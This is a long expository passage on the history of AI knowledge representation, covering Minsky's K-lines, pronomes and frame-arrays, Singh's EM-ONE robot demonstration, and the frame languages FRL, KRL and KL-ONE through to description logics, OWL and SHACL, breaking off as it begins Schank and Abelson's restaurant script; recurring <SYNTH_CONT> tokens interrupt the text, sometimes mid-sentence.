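"Agent" now usually means a program, often a language model, that works toward a goal by itself. Minsky's agents are about the size of a subroutine. A team of language models that send each other messages in English is a different sort of society, because every member is a generalist. Minsky thought his agents were too simple to understand each other's languages, so he had to explain how they could cooperate without talking to each other.

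### K-lines and pronomes

His main answer was the K-line, short for "knowledge-line", which he had introduced as a theory of memory in *K-Lines* (Minsky, 1979). When a person solves a problem, a K-line attaches itself to the agents active at that moment. Activating the K-line later switches those agents on again and partly restores the state of mind in which she solved the problem. The book's section on K-lines illustrates this with an image from Kenneth Haase, a student at MIT. Before repairing a bicycle, a person smears her hands with red paint, which marks every tool she uses. The next time, she can take out all the red-marked tools before she starts. She uses other colours for other jobs, so one tool can carry several.

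A frame describes a thing, while a K-line only lists which parts of the mind were active when it was formed. This makes it easy to store, and it brings back ways of working as well as facts. But it also includes parts that were tried and didn't help, just as the mechanic gets paint on a wrench that doesn't fit. Minsky wrote that K-lines would need cleverer policies to deal with this, but left those for later.

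Minsky discussed another difficulty in *Re-Membering*. A K-line from an old problem switches on agents that may conflict with those already working on the present one. The mind could give priority to the old agents, but this risks wiping out its current thoughts. It could also favour the present agents, or silence both wherever they clash. Ideally it would switch on only the old agents that will help, but Minsky thought this too much to ask of any simple strategy.

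Some K-lines stand for familiar things. The one for "apple" switches on agents for its colour, shape and taste, each in a different part of the mind. These connections are permanent. Minsky also needed a way to hold an apple in mind during a single task, so he proposed the pronome, named after the pronoun. According to *Pronomes and Polynemes*, a pronome is a temporary K-line with a fixed role, such as the place where an action ends, and it attaches for a while to whatever fills that role.

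### Putting a block on a tower

The roles come from the Trans-frame, Minsky's frame for a change from one state to another. The basic version in *Trans-Frame Pronomes* has four roles: Origin, Destination, Difference and Trajectory. A larger version adds others, including the actor, the instrument, the goal and any obstacles.

Suppose a girl puts a block on top of a tower. *Generalizing with Pronomes*, which uses an apple and a pail as its example, begins with the simplest memory she could form of this skill, an ordered list of the agents that worked. She activates "block", looks for it, moves and grasps, then activates "tower top", looks for it, moves and lets go. Replaying the list would put another block on the tower without further thought, but it would never put a spoon in a bowl. Minsky proposed dividing the list into two scripts, one that assigns things to roles and one that refers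 only to the roles.

| Script | What the mind activates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The K-line for "block", then Origin takes hold of it | Origin stands for the block |
| Assignment | The K-line for "tower top", then Destination takes hold of it | Destination stands for the tower top |
| Action | Origin, then Look-for, Move and Grasp | Her hand holds the block |
| Action | Destination, then Look-for, Move and Ungrasp | The block is on the tower |

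To put a spoon in a bowl, she changes the assignments and runs the same action script. This works like a procedure with two parameters, one of the oldest devices in computing. Minsky's contribution was to suggest how a brain might do this with switches that form temporary connections.

The account is not quite consistent. Minsky first assigned the apple to a role called Object and its location to Origin, but in the script he assigned the apple itself to Origin. A programmer would have to choose between them. A hand that goes to a remembered location will pick up whatever is there, while a hand that looks for an apple may take a different one from across the room.

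The girl also needs to remember what she did. In *How Trans-Frames Work*, Minsky built such a memory out of AND-agents, which switch on only when both of their inputs are on. His example is a sentence about Jack driving from Boston to New York. Each terminal of the frame is an AND-agent with one input from the trip-frame and the other from a pronome. If the trip-frame is active and someone wonders about the Destination, both inputs of the Destination terminal are on, and it activates the K-line for New York. The terminals begin with unused K-lines attached, and learning happens when each K-line records whatever is active as its role comes up. For the girl, the K-line at the Destination terminal would record the tower top.

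This is Minsky's most precise account of frames, and a programmer could implement it in an afternoon. It explains how a value attaches to a terminal, which he had left open in 1974. It doesn't explain markers, because an unused K-line records whatever is active, whether or not it is suitable.

### Frame-arrays

In *How Picture-Frames Work*, the same design describes a scene, with nine signals for directions of looking in place of the pronomes. When a person glances to the upper left, the signal for that direction also opens the upper-left terminal of the frame, which records what she sees there. Later, if she only imagines looking that way, the same signal brings the record back. Minsky thought this could make remembering a room seem as real as being in it.

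Several such frames can form a frame-array, Minsky's new name for the frame-system of 1974. A visitor takes a room for a living room, notes a window on the left and a table on the right, and then realises that it's a kitchen table. In *Picture-Frames*, Minsky proposed that all the visitor's room-frames share the same terminals, so she can replace the living-room frame with the kitchen frame without having to note the positions of the window and the table again.

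People should be able to recognise several different things at once by using different frames side by side, but Minsky left open how they see many faces in a crowd when a face-frame can describe only one. In *The Frame Idea*, he doubted that people copy the frame for every face. Perhaps, he wrote, they match the frame to one face and assume that it applies to everything else that looks similar.

### One event in several realms

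A Trans-frame can describe events in which nothing moves. In the early 1970s Roger Schank, who worked on programs that understand language, represented many situations with a few basic relations, including one for moving an object, one for passing on information (as when John tells Mary his telephone number), and one for transferring ownership (as when Mary buys John's house). In *Trans-Frames*, Minsky argued that people represent all three in the same form because a skill learned with one then works with the others. Driving from Boston to New York and then from New York to Washington has the same result as driving from Boston to Washington. Similarly, if you buy John's house and sell it to Mary, she ends up owning it just as if she had bought it from him. In each case the thinker joins two frames by matching the Destination of the first to the Origin of the second.

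The analogy has limits that Minsky didn't discuss there. After the sale John no longer has the house, but after the telephone call he still knows his number. The rule that a giver no longer has what he gave therefore fails for information, and a thinker who carries it over needs to learn an exception for that realm, perhaps with the help of a censor.

Minsky came to think that people keep several such descriptions of an event at the same time. *Several Thoughts at Once* gives the example "Mary gives Jack the kite", which describes a movement, a change of ownership and a social act. He suggested that the three lines of thought don't interfere with each other because they use different agents, just as people can easily imagine an apple as both red and round. In *Common Sense*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Minsky (2005) linked the descriptions and called the result a panalogy,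 for "parallel analogy". When Charles gives Joan a book, the matching parts of each description attach to the same role in a larger structure.

| Realm | What Charles has at first | What changes | A question Joan could settle here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The book in his hand | The book moves to her hand | Can she start reading now? |
| Dominion, or control | The right to use the book | She gains permission to use it | May she write in the margins? |
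| Social | A motive, perhaps generosity | The relationship between them | Does she owe him a favour? |

Suppose the sentence were "Charles gave Joan the house". The physical description fails, because houses don't move from hand to hand. A listener with a panalogy can switch to the realm of control, where the giver, the gift and the recipient are already in place, instead of starting again to work out who gave what to whom. A panalogy extends the idea of a frame-array from viewpoints on a room to ways of thinking. Singh described a mechanism for it from the 1986 book, the paranome, which is a set of linked pronomes. When one of them changes a description, the others make the corresponding changes in theirs. A person might keep one record of where a block is relative to her body and another of where it is in the room, and a paranome would keep the two in agreement. The agencies that use these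 records don't have to send each other messages, which is why Singh thought this might be the most common way that Minsky's agents communicate.

Minsky gave his main reason for this duplication in *Knowledge needs Multiple Representations*. Every way of representing knowledge works well in some realms and badly in others, so someone who has several can switch when one works badly. He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that any good theorist knows six or seven equivalent ways to represent the same physics and keeps them all in the hope that they will suggest different guesses. On this view, a person who is short of ideas may need another description of the problem more than additional facts.

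A thinker must still decide when to switch. In the 2005 draft, Minsky had an imaginary student ask about this, and replied that more research on semantics would eventually clarify such questions. In *Cross-Realm Correspondences* he had allowed control over language to pass at one moment to the realm that is working most successfully and at the next to the one in the most difficulty. These opposite rules both seem plausible, but he did not explain what decides between them. He also did not say who links the roles in the first place. In the example of the book, the links come largely from ordinary language, since English already uses "give" in all three realms. A person who links two realms for the first time has no such help, and her case is more interesting for a theory of new ideas.

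### A popular idea and an unbuilt theory

Minsky thought the 1974 memo had spread partly because it was vague. He wrote in *The Frame Idea* that Fahlman and Goldstein "claimed to understand" him and then explained many details he hadn't imagined. "Frame-based" programming became popular, but to his surprise frame-arrays, which he considered the more important idea, did not.

The difference may be due to what each idea requires of a programmer. A single frame is a record with named blanks, which she can write and use immediately. For a frame-array, she must also decide which blanks two frames share and how each change of viewpoint alters their contents. Minsky had already found in 1974 that this is hard even when the only change is that someone walks forward through a room.

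The 1986 theory required much more, and Singh reported in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of it, despite the book's popularity. One difficulty was that Minsky presented the theory in fragments and at many levels, with the mechanical parts scattered through the text and identified only in the glossary. He also left many details for others to fill in. Singh also blamed the division of artificial intelligence into dozens of specialities, and thought few researchers in the 1980s and 1990s could comfortably take in learning, language, perception and action together. He compared the theory with Soar, Newell's general theory of the mind, which resembles it in several ways. But Newell wanted the smallest set of mechanisms that would do everything, and programmers had built one version of Soar after another.

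Singh did find programs that came close to particular parts of the theory.

| Part of the theory | Nearest program | What it lacked in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| K-lines | Jaime Carbonell's derivational analogy (1983), which replays the whole search that led to an old solution, including the failed branches | A network of simple agents for the memory to switch on |
| Pronomes, Trans-frames and picture-frames | Robert Hearn's simulated robot, whose behaviour they direct | A good way to describe larger agencies, which Singh thought hard for any language of this kind |
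| Many agents with different methods | Blackboard systems, in which separate programs read from and write to a shared store | Good control, once hundreds of agents take part |
| Agencies with their own assumptions | Cyc, a database of over a million commonsense facts and rules, divided into sections that may contradict each other | Much knowledge about thinking itself |

Carbonell's program is the best evidence that the theory helped anyone, because Singh says its idea came directly from K-lines. It also settled whether to remember failures, which Minsky had left open. Minsky didn't want to paint the wrench that failed to fit, but the program deliberately keeps failures, which can save a later search from repeating them.

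### EM-ONE: two robots and a table

Singh then tried to build part of the theory himself. *Computing commonsense* (Singh, Minsky and Eslick, 2004) described an architecture in development that would have several layers of reflection and reason coherently across several representations. Singh reported what he had built in his doctoral thesis, *EM-ONE* (2005). EM-ONE is named after *The Emotion Machine*, in which Minsky reorganised the theory around critics and ways to think. A critic recognises a type of problem, either in the world or in the system's own reasoning, and selects a way of thinking that suits it. For example, if an action has an unexpected result, a critic may start a search for why nobody predicted it.

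EM-ONE controls two simulated robots, Green and Pink, in a world with realistic physics. Each has one arm and a magnetic hand, and they can fasten sticks to boards. The program's knowledge consists of short stories, written in a frame language with slots for the actor, the action and the object. One is about a robot that wants a stick attached to a board, attaches it, and then sees that it is attached. In the thesis, a robot "wants" something when a list of current conditions contains a "want" entry for it.

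The demonstration has ten scenes. Green's goal is a table, and there is already a board with two legs. No stored story shows how to get a table, so a critic restates the goal, using a story that equates a table with a board and four attached sticks. Another critic finds the story about attaching a stick and proposes doing the same. Before acting, the program predicts several possible outcomes. One is that Pink will pull the stick off again, but the program rates this as unlikely because Pink is far away. Green then tries to attach the stick and fails because there is no room for it under the board.

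The reflective critics then examine a record of the program's recent reasoning. One of them finds a story in which the stick has to fit beneath the board, and notices that the program didn't use it when predicting success. It changes the prediction step to consult the story. On the next attempt, the program rejects the plan. It has no other plan for one robot, so it looks for a story with two. Green calls Pink over. Pink sees Green holding a stick, infers that Green is taking the table apart, and begins to detach a leg. Green objects and repeats the failed attempt where Pink can see it. Pink now draws the right conclusion and lifts the board while Green puts in the leg.

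EM-ONE models how two agents can misunderstand each other and repair the misunderstanding, which most programs of its time ignored. But Singh supplied a great deal by hand. He wrote the critics and the stories for this scenario. Each scene ran as a separate network of critics, and he set its starting conditions himself, selecting them from the simulator's output and what remained of the previous scene. He also passed the program's chosen actions to the simulator by hand. The robots did not interpret images, because the program received information about which objects were touching or attached directly from the simulator. Singh pointed out that many critics served in several scenes, which shows some generality, but he did not claim that the networks would work on other problems.

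When EM-ONE learns from its failure, it resembles Sussman's HACKER, which Singh named as the original inspiration for the thesis. Each program looked up a requirement in something its author had written, HACKER in a comment and EM-ONE in a story. Singh made clear that EM-ONE already had the explanation and that the critic only made sure the program would use it. The example therefore supports the idea that a second process can usefully watch the first, but it doesn't test whether such a process could find the relevant story among a million others.

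EM-ONE also covers less of the theory than its name suggests. It has frames with roles, stories that join a state to the action that changes it, and critics that monitor the program's own reasoning. Minsky's design had six layers, and Singh implemented the lowest three, for reacting, deliberating and reflecting. The other three were for comparing one's actions with models of oneself, with the opinions of others and with one's ideals. Singh left panalogy for future work, so the robots can't transfer a half-understood event from the physical realm to the social one and keep its roles. Morgan (2013), who had built much of the simulated world, continued in the same direction with Funk2, a programming language he presented in 2009 for tracing the activity of a large system of critics.

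### Too loose to test, or a map for builders

One can read this history as evidence against the theory. Where two rules were possible, Minsky often allowed both, as with control over language, so almost any behaviour would agree with what he wrote. Singh observed that the EM-ONE program could have been written with the technology of the early 1970s. If so, a lack of computing power didn't keep people from building at least this much.

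Minsky had a different aim for the book. In 1977 he had already answered colleagues who wanted lower-level details, arguing that details don't matter if a machine built from them can't think, and that the field lacked good ideas about how a mind is organised as a whole. On this reading, *The Society of Mind* describes that overall organisation and can reasonably leave the implementation to others. Singh read it this way, and wrote his review partly as a guide for people who wanted to implement it.

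The parts of the theory differ too much for either reading to cover them all. The frame made of AND-agents and the two-script skill are definite enough to program and to criticise. How to choose a K-line, how to settle conflicts between old and present thoughts, and when to change realms are problems that the theory names but does not solve. When someone like Carbonell solves one of them, he deserves most of the credit. The map reading is more convincing for the overall design, because a builder can at least try the design with and without a given part. Singh saw how to do this with EM-ONE. Its reactive layer can run by itself, so one could turn on the deliberative and reflective layers and measure how much the robots improve. He left that experiment for future work.

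Singh expected time to prove the book's central hypothesis, that intelligence comes from a vast diversity of methods and "not from any single, perfect principle". Language models have complicated the question, because they acquire their common sense through one training procedure. The trained network may contain many different mechanisms, as Minsky would have expected, but its designers did not have to identify them and write each one.

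## Frame languages: KRL, FRL, KL-ONE and their descendants

Many people implemented individual frames like those in Minsky's 1974 memo, but few tried to implement the theory in *The Society of Mind*. By 1977 two groups had designed frame languages, which are programming languages whose basic unit of data is a frame. Minsky had left most of the details open, so the designers had to decide how a program stores a terminal, where it looks for a default, and what it does when two frames conflict.

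### FRL and NUDGE

FRL, the Frame Representation Language, came from Minsky's laboratory. *The FRL Manual* (Roberts and Goldstein 1977) describes it as an addition to LISP, the usual programming language of artificial intelligence research at the time. An FRL frame has slots, which Minsky called terminals, and each slot can hold six kinds of entry, called "facets".

| Facet | What it holds |
|---|---|
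| Value | What the program knows about this case |
| Default | What to assume if there is no value |
| Requirement | A test for values, like Minsky's marker |
| If-needed | A procedure that can work out a value |
| If-added | A procedure that runs when a value goes in |
| If-removed | A procedure that runs when a value comes out |

The last three hold attached procedures, which are short programs that belong to a slot. FRL also has inheritance. A slot named AKO, for "a kind of", links a frame to a more general one, so the specific frame can use the general one's contents. Lecture notes from MIT list inheritance and attached procedures as optional in Minsky's original conception, but both became standard in frame languages.

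The main program written in FRL was NUDGE, an assistant for arranging people's time, which Goldstein and Roberts described in *NUDGE, a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Program*. Ordinary scheduling programs need complete and exact constraints, but a person who asks to meet a colleague next week leaves out the length, the place and much else. NUDGE has a hierarchy of frames for the typical activities, people, plans and purposes of a group project. It uses them to supply missing details and resolve minor inconsistencies, then passes the completed request to an ordinary scheduler. Goldstein and Roberts called this approach knowledge-based rather than power-based, because knowing what is typical saves a great deal of search. It suits office work, where someone can write down what a typical meeting is like.

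### A birthday party in FRL

Minsky's birthday party example also became a program, the planner in Clemenson's *A Birthday Party Frame System* (1977), which represents each basic decision about the party as a frame. The user makes the decisions, and the program checks that they are consistent and produces a finished plan and a shopping list. The example below uses the same mechanisms but is much smaller.

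| Frame | Slot | Facet | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event | Host | Requirement | Must be a person |
| Social event | Place | If-needed | Look up the host's home and store it here |
| Social event | Place | If-added | Write the address on the invitations |
| Social event | Dress | Default | Everyday clothes |
| Birthday party | AKO | Value | Social event |
| Birthday party | Food | Default | Cake |
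| Birthday party | Dress | Default | Sunday best |
| Jack's party | AKO | Value | Birthday party |
| Jack's party | Host | Value | Jack |
| Jack | Home | Value | 12 Elm Street |

Suppose a program needs to know where Jack's party is.

1. It looks in the place slot of Jack's party for a value and then for a default, and finds neither.
2. It follows the AKO links to the birthday party and the social event, and finds no value or default there either.
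3. It searches the same frames again for an if-needed procedure and finds one in the social event.
4. FRL runs this procedure on behalf of Jack's party, so "the host" means Jack. The procedure looks up his home and stores 12 Elm Street in the place slot of his party.
5. The new value sets off the if-added procedure, which writes the address on the invitations.

Roberts and Goldstein give a similar procedure for meetings, which looks up the participant's office. FRL does not go on to step 3 automatically, so programmers have to decide when to run if-needed procedures. The manual suggests labelling each procedure by type, for example to distinguish those that deduce an answer from those that ask the user.

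A search for the food ends sooner, at the birthday party's default, cake. If Jack's mother then records ice cream as the food for his party, the program finds that value first, and if she deletes it, the answer goes back to cake. Reiter's default logic reproduced this ability to change answers as new facts come in, but with much more computation. FRL needs only a few lookups because it never looks elsewhere for facts that conflict with the answer, so if another frame records that Jack can't eat eggs, the program still returns cake.

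Looking in the nearest frame first also handles the Boojum, the albino Snark. The program finds the colour white in the Boojum frame before it reaches the more general Snark frame, so it answers white and the rule about Snarks can stay as it is. The method works less well when a frame has two parents. Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so FRL follows both AKO links and returns everything it finds. A program that looks up whether he is a pacifist gets both yes and no in one list.

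In FRL, a value in a specific frame replaces the inherited general one, but requirements accumulate, so a birthday party has to meet its own requirements and those of social events. A program can check them with a command that reports whether each test came out true, false or unknown, but each test has to be something LISP can run. A teaching page from the University at Buffalo (2001) sets out a party frame in which the present "must please host". A human reader understands this, but a programmer would still have to write a test for it, and the test would need information about what Jack likes.

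A frame's meaning depends partly on how the system looks up values. Roberts and Goldstein provided two methods. One tries the value and then the default in each frame before moving up to the next. The other looks for a value all the way up and considers defaults only if there is none. If someone enters sandwiches as the value for food at social events, the first method still returns cake for Jack's party, while the second returns sandwiches. The rules for running procedures also changed. HOPL's *Frame Representation Language*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of programming languages, reproduces a guide to FRL from July 1977, when adding a value ran every if-added procedure the slot had inherited. By the September manual, FRL stopped at the nearest frame that had an if-added procedure. The same frame could therefore behave differently in September than in July.

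### KRL and its critics at home

KRL, the Knowledge Representation Language, was more ambitious. Daniel Bobrow of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto and Terry Winograd of Stanford University designed it, and their 1977 paper, *An Overview of KRL*, presents it as a language for programs that understand what people tell them. Winograd, who had studied at MIT, discusses Minsky's work in the Charles Babbage Institute's *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991).

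In KRL, one object can have several descriptions at once. In an example from the overview, Rusty visits Danny and Terry. KRL can describe this event both as a visit, with slots for the visitor and the people visited, and as a journey, with slots for the destination and the means of transport. A program can use whichever description suits its purpose. This brought KRL closer than FRL to Minsky's view of thinking as movement between viewpoints.

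KRL also let programmers control how a program reasoned. According to HOPL, KRL programs could put processes on a priority list and set how much effort went into each. They could also change the basic procedures for building, comparing and retrieving memory structures. A program might therefore compare an object with a frame quickly in one situation and thoroughly in another, as Fahlman had wanted in his desk and unicorn examples.

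Bobrow and Winograd (1977), in *Experience with KRL-0*, reported on the first version of KRL after they and their colleagues had written test programs in it. They discussed its problems more than its successes because they had learned most from the problems. KRL-0 had many ways to write a description, but they had not worked out exactly what each meant or how they combined. The general procedure for comparing descriptions had so many options that users found it hard to control. The programs also ran slowly and needed too much memory. Bobrow and Winograd planned a second version with a clearer account of meaning, but they never turned it into a widely used system. By 1986 Winograd had come to doubt, partly for philosophical reasons like those of Dreyfus, that programs of this kind could understand language.

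The same group did better with a smaller program, GUS, which Bobrow, Winograd and four colleagues described in 1977. GUS acted as a travel agent for flights within California. It had a frame for a trip, with slots for the date, the destination and the times, and it asked the customer about each empty slot. When it asked one customer what time he wanted to leave, he replied that he had to be in San Diego before ten in the morning. GUS put this in the arrival time slot and proposed a flight. Its designers warned that a smooth conversation made the program look far more capable than it was. But the method was practical, because a program does not need to choose between frames when the conversation is about one kind of task. Voice assistants and automated telephone services later used the method widely.

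### If every property can change

KRL ran into trouble partly because its designers wrote programs in it before they had fixed the meaning of its notation. Ronald Brachman, who designed the frame language KL-ONE in the late 1970s, thought frames in general had a similar fault. He explained it in his 1985 essay "I Lied about the Trees". The title comes from a riddle that asks what is big and grey, has a trunk and lives in trees. The answer is an elephant, and the teller admits to having lied about the trees.

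Brachman complained that most frame systems let programmers override any property. A programmer can override the default grey for an albino elephant, or the trunk for an elephant that has had an accident. She can therefore also enter a teapot as an elephant with an unusual number of exceptions, and nothing in the frame will show the mistake. FRL even had an entry whose only function was to block whatever a slot would otherwise inherit.

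This matters most when somebody wants to define a concept. A triangle always has three sides, but if the program stores that number only as a default, it can't conclude that a three-sided polygon is a triangle or that a triangle must have three sides. It also can't work out any AKO links, so a person has to enter all of them. Hayes had noticed that a frame for parties is similarly ambiguous, since it could either describe parties or give the conditions for recognising one.

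KL-ONE removed the ambiguity by distinguishing two kinds of concept. A defined concept, such as "triangle", has conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. A primitive concept, such as "elephant", has only necessary conditions, because nobody can say exactly what makes something an elephant. Slots, which KL-ONE calls roles, can limit the kind and number of their fillers. No concept can override what it inherits. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Definitional Taxonomies* (Weida, 1991) describes KL-ONE as the origin of a family of such systems.

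In return, KL-ONE's users got the classifier, a program that frames with defaults could not support. One concept includes another if everything that fits the second must also fit the first. The classifier compares each new definition with the existing ones and puts it in the right place in the hierarchy. If someone defines a children's party as a party whose guests are all children, and later defines a party for schoolgirls, the classifier finds that the second is a kind of the first, though nobody has entered the link.

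This answer to Brachman's complaint works for triangles, but Minsky had argued that people know what a chair is without being able to define it. KL-ONE can represent "chair" as a primitive concept, but then the classifier can never recognise a chair from its legs and seat, which is what Minsky's frames were for. This limitation matters little in fields where experts agree on definitions, but it is a serious problem for common sense.

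### A small addition that makes inclusion hard to check

The classifier checks inclusion constantly, so the time each check takes matters. Brachman and Hector Levesque studied this time in 1984 using two very small languages. The simpler one, FL⁻, has three ways to build a description out of plain names, and FL adds a fourth.

| Expression | Meaning | Language |
|---|---|---|
| (AND party outing) | Something that is both a party and an outing | Both |
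| (ALL guest child) | Something whose guests are all children | Both |
| (SOME guest) | Something with at least one guest | Both |
| (RESTR guest adult) | Those guests who are adults | FL only |

In FL⁻ the check is easy. Suppose a children's party is (AND party (ALL guest child)), and a school party is (AND party (SOME guest) (ALL guest (AND child (SOME school)))). To find out whether the first includes the second, the program looks in the second for a match to each part of the first. "Party" appears in both. The second also has an ALL for guests, and its inner description contains "child", so the school party is a kind of children's party. The reverse check fails because the children's party has no part that matches (SOME guest).

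Before comparing two descriptions, the program has to merge any ALL expressions about the same slot into one. It then compares each part of one description with each part of the other at most once, so two descriptions with a hundred parts each need at most about 10,000 comparisons.

The addition in FL looks harmless, since people talk about "the guests who are adults" all the time. But it allows conclusions that no part-by-part comparison can find. Consider a party that fits both of these descriptions:

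- (ALL (RESTR guest (SOME allergy)) adult): every guest who has an allergy is an adult.
- (ALL (RESTR guest (ALL allergy mild)) adult): every guest whose allergies are all mild is an adult.

It follows that every guest is an adult. A guest with an allergy falls under the first description. A guest with no allergies falls under the second, because in logic "all of the guest's allergies are mild" is true when there are none. The conclusion needs both descriptions. FL has no word for "or", but this pair makes the program consider two cases. Each further pair can double the number of cases, so twenty pairs can produce more than a million.

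Brachman and Levesque proved that checking inclusion in FL is at least as hard as checking whether a formula of propositional logic is true in every case. So no method can always check inclusion in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the descriptions, unless P equals NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it.

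Brachman and Levesque concluded that a designer has to trade what a language can express against how quickly a program can reason in it. In 1989, Manfred Schmidt-Schauß proved that no program can decide inclusion in every case for the full KL-ONE. Bernhard Nebel proved in 1990 that checking inclusion is hard even with only AND and ALL if definitions can refer to other definitions, since writing out all the references can make a short definition enormously long.

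Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil objected in 1991 that small languages are too weak for many of the definitions people need, such as those in medicine. A user who can't state a definition gains nothing from quick, complete answers about other definitions. They preferred a rich language and a program that chooses how much computation to use on each question. The dispute is about worst-case running time, which may rarely occur in practice, and experience has partly supported Doyle and Patil. In the late 1990s Ian Horrocks wrote a classifier called FaCT for a language much richer than FL. Despite its very long worst-case running time, it organised a large set of medical concepts in minutes, because the definitions doctors write seldom contain long chains of interacting cases.

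### Description logics and OWL

The languages that descended from KL-ONE became known as description logics. Each is a fragment of logic with a fixed list of permitted constructions, and researchers have worked out how much computation reasoning requires for many such lists. The best-known product of this work is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which the World Wide Web Consortium adopted as a standard in 2004. Its designers hoped that programs could use published definitions to combine information from different websites.

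A second version followed in 2009, with three restricted forms for fast reasoning. One of them, EL, has no ALL, but it has AND and a stronger form of SOME, which can require a filler of a particular kind, such as at least one guest who is a child. In EL, a program can check inclusion in polynomial time, even when definitions refer to each other. This is not true of languages with only AND and ALL, so how long it takes to check inclusion evidently depends less on how many constructions a language has than on which ones it combines.

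EL fits medicine well. SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary for health records, has more than 350,000 concepts. Many have definitions of the form "a disorder that affects some part of the lung and has some virus as its cause", and a classifier can arrange the whole vocabulary into a hierarchy within seconds on an ordinary computer. It places a lung infection caused by an influenza virus under viral lung infection, for example.

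OWL has no defaults. If a user states that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly, a reasoner concludes that there are no penguins. If she then adds a particular penguin, the facts contradict each other and every statement follows from them. She has to rewrite the statement about birds or create a separate class of flying birds, which is the same work that Reiter and Criscuolo's remedy requires. Researchers have added Reiter's default rules to description logics, but Franz Baader and Bernhard Hollunder found that reasoning could become undecidable if the defaults also applied to unnamed individuals, such as a guest whom the facts imply but don't identify, so they limited defaults to named individuals.

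OWL also treats markers unexpectedly. In FRL, the requirement that a host be a person is a test, and a party with a cat as its host fails it. In OWL, the same requirement is a fact about hosts, so a reasoner infers that the cat is a person. It detects a mistake only if someone has also stated that no cat is a person. Similarly, if a party must have exactly one host and the data list Jack and John, the reasoner infers that "Jack" and "John" name the same person. If the data list no host, it infers that an unlisted one exists. This suits incomplete information from many websites but is of little help in checking an invitation list.

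In 2017 the Consortium published SHACL, a separate language for checking whether data have the right shape. A SHACL rule can require exactly one host and report an error if the data contain two. It can also state a default value, which a program that checks data ignores but other software can use, for instance to fill in a blank on a form. SHACL thus tests data against conditions like the markers Minsky attached to a terminal, but treats the defaults he attached there only as suggestions for form designers.

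### Cyc's change of language

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat (1950–2023) began in 1984, is the largest attempt to write down common sense by hand. It first used a frame language that grew out of the one he had used for his earlier program Eurisko. Frames were convenient for facts that relate one thing to another, such as that Jack's home is 12 Elm Street. They were awkward for facts about three things, such as that Jane lives nearer to Jack than to Tom, and for statements such as "either Jack or his sister will be the host", which fits no single slot. By about 1990 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha had moved Cyc to a language based on logic. They kept defaults by treating most rules as true only until a better argument defeats them. They also kept special-purpose methods, so a person writes a statement in logic and the program can store and use it in whichever form is fastest. This is a reasonable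 settlement of the dispute between Hayes and Minsky, because logic defines what a statement means and the program can still use other methods to reason with it.

### Frames in use today

Companies sold frame systems in the 1980s, mainly for building expert systems, which are programs that give advice in a specialised field. KEE, one of the best known, had slots, defaults, inheritance from several parents and attached procedures. Programmers were also adopting object-oriented languages, which organise a program around classes of objects that inherit from one another. These languages overlap so much with frame systems that a programmer today may use something very close to FRL without having heard of frames. The main difference is that an object usually hides its data behind its own procedures, whereas any program can read a frame's slots directly.

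The most visible descendants of KL-ONE in 2025 and 2026 are in medicine and biology. Health services use SNOMED CT in patient records, and biologists use the Gene Ontology, a structured vocabulary of what genes do, to interpret experiments. Many people who write such vocabularies use Protégé, a free editor from Stanford University. Its developers dropped direct support for frames after version 3.5 in favour of OWL, which they considered more expressive and an industry standard. Schema.org, a simpler vocabulary that Guha helped to found, lets shops and cinemas label their web pages with types and slots so that search engines can read prices and starting times.

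Frames also have a new use in software built on language models. When a model operates another program, such as a calendar, developers usually give it a description of each action that lists named slots, the type of value each slot takes, and which slots are required. The model fills in the slots from an ordinary request. NUDGE had to get missing details from frames that people had written, but the model can draw on what it has learned from text about what is typical, so the description can be as simple as a printed form.

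### The five questions applied

Frame languages specify completely what the system stores. FRL's slots and facets are defined precisely enough to reimplement from the manual, and description logics also define exactly what each expression means. A lecturer at the University of Rochester rightly pointed out that frames are as much a way of structuring knowledge as a way of stating facts, and the structure has spread furthest.

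In FRL, a person chooses the frame a program starts with, such as Jack's party. A classifier finds the place of a new concept by itself, but it needs a full definition, and Minsky's hotel guest has only a corridor and a door to go on. The best attempt at choosing a frame from such partial evidence came from medicine. Doctors and computer scientists in Boston described the Present Illness Program (PIP) in 1976. It had frames for kidney diseases and related conditions. Certain findings triggered a frame, and the program then asked questions to test it. MIT lecture notes describe PIP as in the spirit of frames because doctors, too, settle on a hypothesis after very little data.

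PIP also had something very like Minsky's difference pointers. Its frame for nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disorder that causes swelling, included advice to consider a disease of the membrane around the heart if the veins in the patient's neck were swollen. Doctors already called such links differential diagnosis and had been collecting them for generations. The pointers therefore worked in a field where people had recorded the common mistakes. General-purpose languages such as FRL and KL-ONE left each programmer to find these mistakes.

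While a program runs, frames in these languages change mainly by having their slots filled. In FRL, a slot could point to a slot in another frame and use its contents, so a programmer could make two views of Minsky's cube share a face. But the programmer would have to write the procedures that detect the viewer's movement and switch views. KRL could hold several descriptions of one event, which came closer to a frame-system, but this was among the features whose meaning its designers struggled to define. These languages kept the stored structure of Minsky's frames but mostly left out the linked frames that change during thought.

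New frames come from copying and combining existing ones. FRL can create a frame for Jack's party from the general party frame, and a KL-ONE user can join two concepts into a third, which the classifier then places in the hierarchy. Neither language repairs a faulty combination, and a classifier that finds a contradiction only reports it.

People supply most of the knowledge in frame systems and their descendants by hand. Classifiers reduce the work by deducing many links that someone would otherwise have to enter, and they catch errors that a tired editor would miss. But the editors of SNOMED CT still write the definitions, and decades after Cyc began, its staff were still adding rules.

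## Scripts and the programs that told stories with them

Programmers used frame languages mainly to describe things and their properties, and seldom to describe sequences of events. At Yale University, Roger Schank and the social psychologist Robert Abelson concentrated on events. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced the script, which holds what people know about an ordinary situation as a series of actions, and SAM, a program that used scripts to understand short stories. They developed the theory in a 1977 book. In his 2011 interview, Minsky described scripts as another representation alongside frames. Other researchers wrote programs that made up stories, a more direct test of whether stored structures can lead to anything new.

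### Lunch in a restaurant

Schank and Abelson's standard example is a meal in a restaurant. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) adapted this version in *Scripts in Memory for Text* before testing the theory on people.

| Part of the script | Contents |
|---|---|
| Roles | Customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner |
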